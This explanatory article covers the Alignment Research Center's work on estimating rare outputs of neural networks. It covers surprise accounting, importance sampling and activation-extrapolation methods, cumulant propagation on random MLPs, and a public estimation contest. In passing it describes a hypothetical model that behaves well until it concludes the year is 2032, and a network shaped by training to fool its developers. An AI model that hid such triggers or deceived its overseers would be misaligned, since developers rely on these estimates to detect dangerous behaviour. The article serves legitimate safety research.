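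A more damaging objection is that the bit counts depend on which alternative circuits are considered. The final OR gate takes 1 bit to specify because Hilton considered only AND and OR gates. If he had allowed all 16 possible two-input gates, it would take 4. Another reader added that the explanation must also specify which gate it is describing, and picking one gate out of 15 takes almost 4 more bits. Hilton accepted that his choice of alternatives, which he calls a reference class, was somewhat arbitrary. He wants to allow explanations that use other reference classes, or several at once, but said that this problem was unresolved and stood in the way of formalizing the method.

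The choice of how to count hardly matters for the circuit, because no reasonable method would close the gap between 23 bits and 107. It matters more for a network, where there is no obvious list of alternatives. Wu found it confusing even to separate the explanation from the estimator that processes it, and anything a researcher builds into the estimator isn't counted. In October 2024 ARC still called surprise accounting "an informal framework with many missing details".

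The remaining objection is that Hilton could check that the circuit outputs TRUE on every input, but a developer can't check every input to a model to rule out a rare disaster. Hilton suggested starting from a claim that sampling can establish, such as that the model does something disastrous less than once in a million times. The developer would find the explanation of that claim with the lowest total surprise, then use it to calculate how likely the disaster is. Hilton expects the 23-bit explanation to be the best one even for the weaker claim that the circuit outputs TRUE on at least 99% of inputs, and that explanation shows that the circuit does so on all of them.

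This only works with enough samples. If someone had tried 50 inputs and seen TRUE each time, the final OR gate alone would give a total of 1 + 50 × 0.415 ≈ 21.8 bits, which is lower than the full explanation's total. The full explanation has the lower total once there are 54 samples. A mechanism too rare to affect any of the samples is a worse problem, because describing it adds bits and saves none, so the explanation with the lowest total would leave it out.

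Hilton's other suggestion may help with this. The developer would first look for the best explanation of the model's overall loss, then adjust it using an objective that focuses on the rare cases. The first step should reward a detailed account of how the model works. Hilton added that ARC was also considering objectives other than surprise for rare cases. According to ARC's later post, it has increasingly judged its estimates by their squared error for a given amount of compute, which is easier to work with and more relevant to estimating small probabilities.

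## Estimating rare outputs of small language models

In October 2024, ARC published its first empirical paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). Wu and Hilton studied how accurately a method can estimate the probability of a rare output with a fixed amount of compute, instead of counting bits. Using transformers trained on ordinary text and code, they compared methods that presume independence with methods that search for inputs producing the output.

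ARC calls the problem low probability estimation. It bears on interpretability because an explanation of how a network produces an output should help researchers estimate how often it does so, even if nobody has seen it happen. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) proposed judging explanations by how well they support such estimates. This ties the standard to a practical use, whereas Hilton had found it hard to say why any particular requirement about bits of surprise was necessary.

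### The task

The problem has three ingredients: a model M, an exact rule D for generating random inputs, and a target token t. The task is to estimate

Pr[ M(x) = t ], with x drawn from D

The model always outputs its highest-scoring token, so all the randomness is in the input.

Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two and four layers, a width of 512 and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. They wrote eight rules for generating inputs. One produces random hexadecimal characters, another random English words, and a third random pieces of Python code ending in a colon. A fourth starts with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" and continues with random capitals and punctuation. Each rule draws its tokens independently, so the inputs are mostly gibberish.

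For each rule, they picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They found the true probabilities by running the models on 2³² (4.3 billion) random inputs. The methods they tested had a budget of about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs. A random sample of that size would produce one of the most common targets at least once a little under half the time, and one of the rarest in about one of every 15,000 samples.

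### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the target output is more common, and then corrects for the change. Let p(x) be the chance of an input x under the original distribution and q(x) its chance under the new one. Each sampled input that produces the target counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, and the estimate is the average over all samples.

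In a made-up example, a model reads two words, each drawn uniformly from a list of 1,000. It outputs the target only for "red red" and "blue green", so the true probability of the target is 2 in a million. A thousand ordinary samples would miss both inputs 99.8% of the time. A search finds that "red" raises the target's score, so the new distribution picks "red" half the time in each position and divides the other half evenly among the remaining 999 words.

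| Input | Original chance | New chance | Weight of each hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| red red | 0.000001 | 0.25 | 0.000004 |
| blue green | 0.000001 | 0.00000025 | 4 |

A thousand samples from the new distribution contain about 250 cases of "red red", which gives an estimate of

250 × 0.000004 ÷ 1,000 = 0.000001

This is half the true value, because the search missed "blue green". About one run in 4,000 will include "blue green" and give an estimate of 0.004, which is 2,000 times too high. The average over a huge number of runs is right, but nearly every run gives an estimate that is too low. Hilton describes the ideal as making all the inputs that produce the target more common by the same factor, which is harder than finding one of them.

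Wu and Hilton built two versions. Independent token gradient importance sampling (ITGIS) changes the odds of each token separately:

1. Run the model on some inputs and use gradients to estimate how much each possible token, in each position, would raise or lower the target's score.
2. Average these estimates over the inputs, which gives every token a score s for each position.
3. Multiply the token's original probability by exp(s/T), where T is an adjustable constant, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
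4. Repeat with inputs from the new distribution, because the averages depend on it.
5. Draw the final samples and weight the hits as above.

This fails if the target depends on a combination of tokens, for example if its score is high only when the last two tokens are the same. Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling (MHIS) therefore scores the whole input:

q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp( target's score on x ÷ T )

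Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, so the method takes a random walk through possible inputs. At each step it picks a position, uses gradients to propose a replacement token that is likely to help, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to their probability under the distribution. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposals from an algorithm that searches for jailbreak prompts.

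### Extrapolating from activations

The other family of methods runs the model on ordinary random inputs, fits a simple distribution to the activations or scores, and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region where the target would have the highest score. It doesn't need to find an input that produces the target.

The simplest version, Gaussian logit difference (GLD), records how far the target's score falls short of the highest score and fits a bell curve to the shortfalls. If the average shortfall is 10 points and the standard deviation is 2, the target has the highest score only when the shortfall drops to zero, five standard deviations below average. On a bell curve that happens about 3 times in 10 million. The fit depends mostly on typical shortfalls, and Hilton found that the curve didn't match the tails well.

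Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) makes fewer assumptions about the shape of the tails:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the activations just before the model turns them into scores for each token.
2. Rescale the activations so that no two directions are correlated and all vary equally.
3. Choose the direction of the smallest activation that would make the model output the target.
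4. Split each recorded activation into a part a along that direction and a remainder b.
5. Presume that a and b are independent, combine every a with every b, and work out the share of the n² combinations that give the target.

Suppose that in 1,000 runs the model never outputs the target, but two runs have an unusually high a and three others have an unusually favourable b. If combining either of those a values with any of those b values would produce the target, then 6 of the million possible combinations produce it, and the estimate is 6 in a million. At full scale, 65,536 activations give 4.3 billion combinations, as many as the samples used to determine the true probabilities. A sorting trick keeps the computation roughly proportional to the number of activations, n, rather than n².

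The last step applies the presumption of independence from ARC's work on heuristic estimators. This presumption can easily be wrong, because the rescaling only removes correlations. Two uncorrelated quantities may still be related in their extreme values, which are what matter here. If a high a never occurs with a favourable b, the true probability in the example is zero.

### How the methods ranked

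Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss. If p is the true probability and q the estimate, the loss is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The loss depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the true probability, so an estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7 whether the true probability is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a billion. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and an estimate of zero has an infinite loss. Because some methods often return zero, Wu and Hilton adjusted every estimate x to axᶜ + b before computing the loss, fitting a, b and c to the true probabilities of the other tokens.

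Both importance sampling methods did better than QLD, which did better than GLD. GLD barely beat the best constant guess, which is equivalent to ordinary sampling after the adjustment. Of the two importance sampling methods, ITGIS did better on smaller models and MHIS on larger ones. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* attributes this to larger models being less linear and responding more to combinations of tokens. Results also varied a good deal between the eight input distributions.

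QLD stopped improving when Wu and Hilton gave it more samples, which they attribute to the independence assumption. More compute reduces the noise in the estimate, but not the error caused by an unnoticed relationship between a and b. Correcting that error would require someone to supply information about the relationship, and QLD has no way to use it.

Importance sampling's lead depends partly on the adjustment. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) reused the same models and input distributions but scored the raw estimates. They objected that fitting the adjustment's constants requires the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. For the rarest tokens, ITGIS and MHIS often found no inputs that produced them and returned zero. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. This bias helped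 it do best under losses that penalize underestimates severely, including Itakura–Saito.

Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the same last-layer activations. It generates a population of artificial activations and discards those where the target is furthest from being the output. It replaces them with copies of the survivors, moves the copies around at random without letting them fall below the cutoff, and then repeats the process with a higher cutoff. The estimate is the product of the survival rates, so if half survive each of 20 stages, it is about 1 in a million. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the method beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model.

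The true probabilities of the rarest tokens are uncertain. A token with probability 1 in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so the typical error is 48%. Parulekar and Liu calculate that this error is too small to explain the differences in how the methods behave, although it affects the scores for the rarest tokens.

### Low probability estimation as a test of explanations

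By Wu and Hilton's scoring, the methods closest to heuristic explanations did worse than methods that contain no explanation. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, wrote in *Low Probability Estimation* that the paper "ultimately presents a negative result for our methods". That is a fair verdict on QLD, although QLD did beat ordinary sampling. QLD might have compared even less well against more advanced samplers, which ARC notes exist and might have beaten ITGIS and MHIS. The researchers didn't try these samplers because they were more interested in activation extrapolation.

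It is weaker evidence about mechanistic explanations, because nobody supplied one. QLD treats everything before the last layer as a black box and learns about the activations by sampling. It doesn't identify any attention head or neuron, or explain why the model would output a particular token after a string of hexadecimal characters. When a listener asked in what sense the method looks inside the model, Hilton agreed that the label was somewhat arbitrary, since the search methods use gradients. He said that ARC hoped to make much more use of the intermediate layers.

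A better estimator of this type might still explain nothing to a person. Hilton said that "explanation" may be a poor word for what ARC has in mind, which is a formal object that an algorithm uses to make deductive estimates and that a human needn't understand. Low probability estimation can therefore measure whether such an object is useful, but not whether anyone has understood the network. A method can also score well without using an explanation, as importance sampling shows. To test explanations, the task also needs a formal rule for which methods count as mechanistic, and ARC still lacked one in 2025.

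ARC persists because search must fail in some cases where presuming independence still gives an estimate, as with the hash function SHA-256. Hilton's more practical example is a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. To catch it by search, testers would have to forge documents realistic enough to trigger the misbehavior. With a mechanistic estimate, they might only need to randomize the details they can't get right, such as the president's name. If three neurons each check one detail and the model misbehaves when all three fire, testers could detect the danger from the estimate without finding a convincing forgery.

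Matolcsi doubts that this can work outside toy settings. If three rare properties each appear in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts, assuming independence gives a chance of 8 in a trillion that a prompt has all three. But real prompts that are extremely unkind may also tend to be untrue, and that correlation comes from the people writing them and may not be recorded in the model. ARC usually answers that the estimate only has to be as good as what the model "knows", but Matolcsi still couldn't explain what that means after a year at ARC.

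His other example is a model triggered by the prime factors of a particular huge number that nobody can yet factorize. Any distribution that testers could write down would give the right factors an astronomically small probability, so even a perfect estimate would be too small to act on. Matolcsi does see promise in training a model to lower the estimated probability, without treating the estimate as a true measure of risk.

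Wu and Hilton's setting is also far from the failures that worry safety researchers. A developer who feared a single output token could block it, as ARC points out, but a dangerous plan would take many tokens and perhaps several interactions with the outside world.

### Longer outputs and larger models

Later sampling methods estimate more realistic failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer when its answers to a fixed prompt are sampled at random. They sample from an unsafe version of the model that they create, then reweight the answers. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, where ordinary sampling would usually find no harmful answers.

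In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) adjust the model's weights by gradient descent until the event becomes common, while penalizing changes that would make the importance weights too uneven. They tested this on GPT-2 small and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion parameters) for over 300 events as rare as 1 in a billion. In the setting where they could best check the answers, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than 1 in 10 million, including the compute used to train the altered model. In GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates for such events typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth.

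These methods do not require an explanation of how the model works. Activation extrapolation has advanced less on trained models, and Parulekar and Liu did not test it beyond the same four-layer transformer. Hilton said in 2025 that ARC had not shown that mechanistic estimates can match sampling in realistic transformers. Mechanistic estimation requires finding and using the large amount of structure in a trained network, so ARC went back to networks with random weights, which have no such structure.

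## Matching random sampling on networks with random weights

In 2025 ARC also adopted a new standard, by which an explanation is good enough if the estimate it supports is at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of compute. Before then, ARC had no particular benchmark for when a method was good enough, according to its *Competing with sampling*. ARC still uses surprise accounting as its test of full understanding.

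Averaging a network's output over N random inputs gives an estimate whose expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. If an explanation can't match that error, running the network is a better way to learn its average behaviour.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that explanations of this quality always exist, and calls the conjecture the matching sampling principle. In its first version, M_θ is a network with architecture M and weights θ, which turns a random input x into a single number. An estimator G receives the weights, an explanation π and a tolerance ε, and returns a guess at the network's average output. Every architecture has an estimator G, and every setting of the weights has an explanation π, such that for every ε:

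1. G takes at most on the order of 1/ε² times as long as one run of the network.
2. (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² × Var[M_θ(x)]
3. G is mechanistic.

The explanation's length may be at most a constant multiple of the length of the weights. The first two conditions describe what sampling achieves with 1/ε² inputs. If ε is 0.01, for example, G may take about as long as 10,000 runs of the network, and its error may be at most 1% of the output's standard deviation.

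This version has a loophole. The explanation could simply be "the average output is 0.42", and G could repeat that number. ARC closes the loophole by giving the network a second input c, called the context, which comes up at random after someone has fixed the explanation. G then has to estimate the average over x for that particular context, and the second condition becomes

E_c[ (G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])² ] ≤ ε² × E_c[ Var_x[M_θ(c, x)] ]

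where E_c is the average over contexts. A context of 100 bits has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, each with its own average output, and an explanation about as long as the weights has no room for them all. It has to contain something about the network that helps with most of them. ARC doesn't require accuracy for every single context, because a network could treat c as a computer program and run it, and no fixed explanation could cover every possible program.

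The principle only asserts that a good explanation exists, which is little use if nobody can find it. ARC therefore has a second version, called "train and explain". A training algorithm T turns a random seed, which sets the initial weights and the choice of training data, into a trained network. An explaining algorithm E turns the same seed into an explanation, in about the same time as T takes. It follows the training run and builds up the explanation as the weights change. The error is now an average over seeds as well as contexts. If E takes as long as T, training and explaining the network takes twice as much computation as training alone, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

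Neither version requires G to check the explanation. Suppose training consists of trying a million random settings of the weights and keeping the one with the highest average output. If there is no structural reason why that setting does so well, E can only describe how T selected it, and G has to assume that the description is correct. ARC accepts this because the accuracy guarantee covers the whole procedure, including E, whereas a compact proof can be checked without trusting its source.

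### Why a deduced estimate might keep up with sampling

ARC argues that an average far from the expected value must have a reason, which can go into the explanation. For example, a circuit with 100 yes-or-no inputs might seem likely to output 1 half the time but actually do so 49% of the time. About 10,000 random inputs would reveal the difference.

One possible reason is that different parts of the circuit use the same input. For "(A and B) and (B and C)", multiplying the probabilities as if the four inputs were independent gives 1/16, but the true probability is 1/8 because B appears twice. If the explanation includes this repetition, we can correct the estimate without running the circuit.

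The circuit might instead depend only on its first ten inputs and happen to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. There is nothing to explain about that percentage, but G can compute it exactly by running all 1,024 cases, given the information that the other 90 inputs are irrelevant.

If G had time for only 512 runs, it would check half of the combinations and count the rest as 50/50. Its expected squared error would be about a quarter of that from 512 random samples, which is a modest advantage. Because of cases like this, ARC claims only that mechanistic estimates can match sampling in general. It expects them to do much better on trained networks, which have far more structure to exploit.

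The conjecture also covers more sophisticated sampling methods. Importance sampling, for example, does better than plain sampling by exploiting a pattern in the network that an explanation could also include. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, conjecture that a mechanistic method with access to the process that produced the weights can match any estimation procedure. They call this bold because it would mean that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, goes further and conjectures that for every problem, mechanistic estimates improve faster with compute than the best empirical method.

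### The missing definition of "mechanistic"

ARC still has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Without the requirement to be mechanistic, the principle would be nearly trivial, because sampling already satisfies the other two conditions on average over its random draws.

Informally, a mechanistic estimate has to follow from the structure of the network. Suppose a rough argument puts a network's average output at 0, and G then runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1, but ARC thinks G should answer 100/2ⁿ, because it has no structural reason to connect those 100 inputs with the others. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects a short explanation to exist, and G may answer 1 once it has that explanation.

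In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer of ARC states the rule as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. This applies to every part of a network and to anything calculated from it. His example is whether numbers below 2³⁰ more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Each number scores +1 if that count is even and −1 if it is odd. If someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 480 even counts and 520 odd ones, the scores add up to −40. A sampler divides by 1,000 and estimates an average of −0.04. A mechanistic estimator treats the unchecked numbers as averaging zero, so it divides by 2³⁰ and gets practically zero. It may still choose the 1,000 numbers at random.

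The boundary with sampling is not always clear. For some activation functions, Wu and colleagues calculate an average by evaluating the function at 100 fixed points. They concede that this is arguably a form of sampling and leave the question open. Real data pose a larger problem, since nobody can deduce from a network's weights how often people ask for homework help. Winer would allow sampling there, arguing that training may have shaped the network to fool its developers, but nothing has shaped the world to fool them.

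Researchers can check an algorithm's speed and accuracy by experiment or proof, and ARC says its views on what counts as mechanistic are firm enough to guide its work. But two researchers who disagreed about whether a borderline algorithm is mechanistic would have no rule to settle the question.

### Explanations that nobody can read

As with low probability estimation, nobody needs to understand the explanation. ARC expects the explanation might be as large as the network, and contrasts its aim of "full, algorithmic understanding" with the partial, human understanding that most interpretability researchers pursue. Hilton has nevertheless presented the matching sampling principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

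That claim is only partly convincing. The standard preserves the field's aim of working out what a network does from its internal calculations, but abandons the aim of explaining the network in a way people can follow. It would suit a developer who wants a reliable estimate of how often a model fails, but not one who wants to read the model's reasoning.

### Random half-spaces and related problems

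ARC began with problems that need no explanation because every parameter is random. The first is to estimate the chance that a random point lies on the chosen side of k planes, each perpendicular to a random direction and dividing space in half. This is also the chance that all k neurons in a single random ReLU layer are on. The presumption of independence gives 1/2ᵏ, but the true chance depends on the angles between the directions. For example, in two dimensions, the chance for two directions 60° apart is 1/3, while the presumption of independence gives 1/4.

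The algorithm adds the half-spaces one at a time. After each step, it replaces the exact description of the overlap so far with the closest polynomial of limited degree. Finding that polynomial by ordinary regression would take time of order 1/ε⁴, too slow to compete with sampling, but a better basis for the polynomials reduces this to about 1/ε².

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the approach to counting the solutions of random logic puzzles and to permanents of random matrices of zeros and ones. ARC reports roughly matching or beating sampling on all of these except the permanents, where its method is further behind. ARC shared the details as working notes rather than as a paper.

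### Wide random networks

The main result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks made of layers of neurons, with no attention. In the study by Wu and colleagues, every layer has the same number of neurons, n, and each weight is drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The inputs also come from a bell curve. The task is to estimate a particular network's average output over all inputs.

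Most theoretical work on random networks averages over the weights instead. That would make this task trivial, because the final weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so the average output over all networks is zero. An individual network's average output is usually not zero, and the algorithm has to find it from the weights.

The method is cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues had introduced for arithmetic circuits. The simplest version, mean propagation, tracks a mean for each neuron and one shared variance per layer:

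1. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Multiply by the weights. The mean of each neuron's weighted sum is the weighted sum of the previous means, and its variance is the shared variance times the sum of the squared weights.
3. Treat the weighted sum as a bell curve. This is a good approximation in a wide random network because the sum has many small, mostly unrelated terms.
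4. Calculate the mean and the mean square after ReLU.
5. Subtract the squared mean from the mean square to get each neuron's variance, and average these variances over the layer.
6. Repeat for each layer, and return the means after the last set of weights.

If a neuron's weighted sum is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, ReLU replaces the negative values with zeros and raises the mean to 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. The negative values contributed half of the original mean square of 1, so the mean square after ReLU is 0.5. The variance is therefore 0.5 − 0.399² ≈ 0.341.

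Suppose a neuron in the next layer takes two such neurons as inputs, with weights 1 and −0.6. Its weighted sum has mean 0.399 × (1 − 0.6) ≈ 0.160 and variance 0.341 × (1 + 0.36) ≈ 0.464. If we approximate the sum with a bell curve of that mean and variance, the mean after ReLU is about 0.359. Two inputs are too few for this approximation, but the steps are the same with 256.

This treats the two earlier neurons as unrelated. The next version, covariance propagation, tracks how much each pair of neurons varies together. If the weighted sums of the two earlier neurons have a covariance of 0.5, the algorithm multiplies it by the fraction of the time each neuron is on, giving a covariance of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 after ReLU. Because the second weight is negative, the variance in the next layer falls to 0.464 − 2 × 0.6 × 0.125 ≈ 0.314, and the estimated mean after ReLU drops from 0.359 to 0.312.

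The multiplication rule for covariances is an approximation, and the exact value in this example is 0.145. The error matters less in a wide network, where the covariance between two different neurons is typically around 1/√n for width n. At a width of 256 that is about 0.06, and the rule is only about 2% too low. But a neuron's variance, which is its covariance with itself, doesn't shrink with width. The rule would give 0.25 for the variance instead of 0.341 at any width, so Wu and colleagues calculate the variances separately and exactly.

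Higher-order versions also track third-order and fourth-order cumulants, which measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The algorithm passes these through ReLU by approximating it with a polynomial fitted to each neuron's bell curve. For third order and above, storing the cumulants in a compressed form, which the team calls factorized, gives the same answer with less compute in wide networks.

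### The theorems

If K is the highest order tracked, the mean squared error shrinks as 1/nᴷ, while the compute needed grows with the width as follows:

| K | Squared error | Compute, basic | Compute, factorized | Sampling to the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/n | n² | n² | n³ |
| 2 | 1/n² | n³ | n³ | n⁴ |
| 3 | 1/n³ | n⁴ | n³ | n⁵ |
| 4 | 1/n⁴ | n⁵ | n⁴ | n⁶ |

Wu and colleagues prove that the basic algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε², the same as sampling. They also prove that the factorized algorithm needs only time of order n/ε², which makes it faster by a factor of the width, provided that ε² is at most of order 1/n². These guarantees are weaker than the table suggests because K must be a whole number, so an error target slightly too strict for K = 2 requires the full computation for K = 3.

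The theorems hold as the width grows while the number of layers stays fixed. The tolerance ε may not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n, and the error is an average over random networks, so the error on an individual network could be larger. The activation functions also have to be polynomials. ReLU isn't a polynomial, so the theorems don't strictly cover the networks in the experiments, although the team believes it could extend the proofs.

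### Measured accuracy

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers. They used about 17 billion random inputs per network to determine the true averages, and repeated each test on five sets of random weights. At a width of 256, the factorized algorithms compared with sampling as follows:

| Hidden layers | Result for the same number of FLOPs |
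|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better than sampling |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once K reaches 4 |

Sampling's squared error is inversely proportional to compute, so sampling would need 100 times more compute to match a method with 100 times lower squared error. On networks with four hidden layers, the best algorithms beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. Spreading the sample points evenly, a standard way to improve on random sampling, gained only a factor of 1 to 10.

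The method's main weakness is with deep networks. The team conjectures that its error grows as (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, and the measurements roughly agree. Doubling the depth at K = 4 would then multiply the error by 16, while sampling's error would stay the same. Narrow networks are also difficult, and tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse on them. Nobody yet knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling on very deep random networks, or on narrow ones when the target error is very small.

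The comparison also depends on counting FLOPs, and ARC's count leaves out redundant operations that its current code performs but an efficient version could avoid. In actual running time, the algorithms still beat sampling with two hidden layers, but ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that they often lose. ARC made no serious attempt to optimize the code, so these losses reflect the implementation more than the method.

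The new standard helped ARC improve its own algorithm. When the team removed the separate treatment of variances and one other correction, the error no longer shrank with width. ARC found both corrections only after it set out to beat sampling. It has since opened a public contest to improve the algorithms further.

### Rare events

The method has a larger advantage on rare events. Wu and colleagues took networks of width 256 with four hidden layers and replaced the ReLU in the last hidden layer with a threshold that outputs 1 if a neuron's weighted sum is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is a probability. They tracked cumulants up to third order, which took as much compute as 5,695 random samples.

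Sampling is nearly useless for probabilities well below 1 in 5,695. At probabilities 100 times lower, around 1 in 570,000, the mechanistic estimate had a relative error of under 30%. It outperformed the other tested methods for probabilities down to nearly 1 in 57 million. At still lower probabilities, no method did much better than always guessing zero.

Third-order cumulants matter because a slight skew has a large effect on the tails. A normally distributed variable exceeds its mean by more than three standard deviations 0.135% of the time. Adding a third cumulant of only 0.1, in units where the standard deviation is 1, raises this to about 0.194%, an increase of over 40%, without changing the mean or variance. Wu and Hilton's simplest method fits a normal distribution to sampled activations, so it misses this effect. Also estimating the third cumulant from the samples improved the results,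 though deducing it from the weights worked best.

This is better evidence for mechanistic estimates than the earlier experiments on language models, where searching for inputs with importance sampling outperformed extrapolating from activations. But the team didn't test importance sampling here, so the results don't show which approach would do better on these networks. The networks also had no hidden danger, and estimating how often a random network's output crosses a threshold is still far from estimating how often a trained model does something disastrous.

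### Training on an estimate

ARC hopes to use such estimates in training because of the same advantage. Ordinary training estimates the error from small batches of examples, so it does nothing to prevent a disaster that never appears in a batch. A mechanistic estimate could still include the probability of that disaster.

In a first test, Wu and colleagues trained a small "student" network of width 8 to copy a random "teacher" of width 16, both with four hidden layers. They joined the two into a single network that feeds the same input to both, and used covariance propagation to estimate the average squared difference between their outputs, A and B:

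E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

They then compared this mechanistic method with ordinary training, using batches of 36 examples to keep the compute per step about equal. After 256 steps, the student had learned something with both methods, but the mechanistic one was slightly less efficient.

The team suggests two reasons. First, the algorithm's guarantees apply to random weights, and the student's weights stop being random as soon as training starts. Second, the noise in an estimate from a batch of random examples differs at each step, so it partly cancels over many steps. The mechanistic estimate has no noise, but it can be wrong in the same direction every time. The experiment shows that training on a mechanistic estimate is possible, but not yet that it has any advantage. It also didn't include a rare event.

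### A trained second layer

In all of these results, π was empty, so the experiments tested only the estimator. ARC compares these experiments to the base case of a proof by induction, where the inductive step would be to update an explanation each time training changes the weights.

ARC's first serious attempt at handling trained weights uses a network with one very wide hidden layer. The first layer of weights stays random and serves as the context c. The second layer of weights, θ, is trained and combines the neurons into a single output, which also passes through an activation function. In the harder form of the problem, an algorithm has to build the explanation from the full record of training, in time proportional to the record's length.

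ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work when the output weights are trained. In a wide random network, low-order cumulants capture most of a distribution and the rest are small. But training can produce output weights that make high-order cumulants the largest, so ignoring them may give a bad estimate.

As a made-up example, suppose training produces a weighted sum that equals 1,000 on one input in a million and 0 on all the others. Its mean is 0.001 and its variance is about 1. A method that tracks only those two numbers would treat the sum as a bell curve and estimate a mean of about 0.4 after ReLU. The true mean is still 0.001, so the estimate is about 400 times too high. Adding a few more cumulants wouldn't help, because the third is about 1,000, the fourth is about a million, and later ones are larger still.

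ARC instead approximates the final weighted sum by a high-degree polynomial in the inputs and uses the polynomial's coefficients as the explanation. When the hidden layer is wide enough for the accuracy required, the coefficients fit within the permitted length, and ARC believes that an algorithm could learn them alongside training. The estimator must then calculate the cumulants of the weighted sum from the coefficients, which requires summing an infinite series. ARC can do this by brute force if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, but in 2025 it was still looking for a fast enough method for layers that are only large.

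This is the only problem here where the estimator receives an explanation, which is a table of coefficients. The table describes how the output depends on the inputs, but doesn't identify what any neuron does. In 2026 Winer wrote that ARC still didn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and using it in an estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

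## A public contest to estimate networks from their weights

In 2026 ARC invited outsiders to test its new standard in a contest run with AIcrowd, which hosts machine-learning competitions. Contestants write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates each output's average over Gaussian inputs. The rules allow any method, including sampling, but ARC said in its announcement that it strongly expected the best methods to be mechanistic.

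### Budget, score and prizes

AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) give the settings for each round:

| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Hidden layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Budget in FLOPs | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 × 10¹² |
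| Opening or closing date | opened 28 May | opened 18 June | closes 17 October |
| Prizes | none | $50,000 | $100,000 |

In every round the budget is enough to run the network about 65,000 times. For each test network, the score is

squared error × max(0.1, compute used ÷ budget)

and the grader averages this over many networks, so lower is better. It measures the error against a reference average from a far larger sample. An entry that goes over budget has its estimates replaced with zeros.

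Contestants can lower their score by reducing either error or compute. With plain sampling, halving the number of samples doubles the squared error, so the score stays about the same anywhere between 6,500 and 65,000 runs. A lower score therefore means more accuracy for the same compute, which is the comparison ARC's standard calls for. The exception is methods that use less than a tenth of the compute budget, which are scored as if they had used a tenth. ARC's own covariance propagation example used 2.35% of the Phase 2 budget but was scored at 10%.

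Of the $150,000 in prizes, $120,000 goes to the best scores and $30,000 to algorithmic contributions. According to AIcrowd, the grader will decide the winners by running each team's chosen entry on new networks, rather than by using the public leaderboards. This check was still in progress for Phase 1 when Phase 2 opened, and the Phase 2 winners are due on 15 November, so the results below are provisional. They may also overstate how well the entries perform, since a contestant called keenanpepper calculated that the Phase 1 leaderboard networks were probably easier than average.

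### Sampling led Phase 1 and cumulants led Phase 2

These are public scores in billionths. The Phase 1 scores are from the final public board in August, and the Phase 2 scores are from around 10 September.

| Phase | Entry | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Team Puffi, mechanistic entry | Modified cumulant propagation | 1,650 |
| 1 | Plain sampling | Random inputs | 650 |
| 1 | Team Puffi, main entry | Evenly spread inputs, corrected with cumulants | 91 |
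| 1 | ednacob (first place) | Unpublished | 18 |
| 2 | Plain sampling | Random inputs | 1,200 |
| 2 | ARC's example | Covariance propagation | 393 |
| 2 | 504aldo (about tenth place) | Third-order cumulant propagation | 5.4 |
| 2 | marius_binner (first place) | Unpublished | 2.7 |

The Phase 1 leader did about 35 times better than plain sampling. The Phase 2 leader did about 440 times better than plain sampling and 145 times better than ARC's example.

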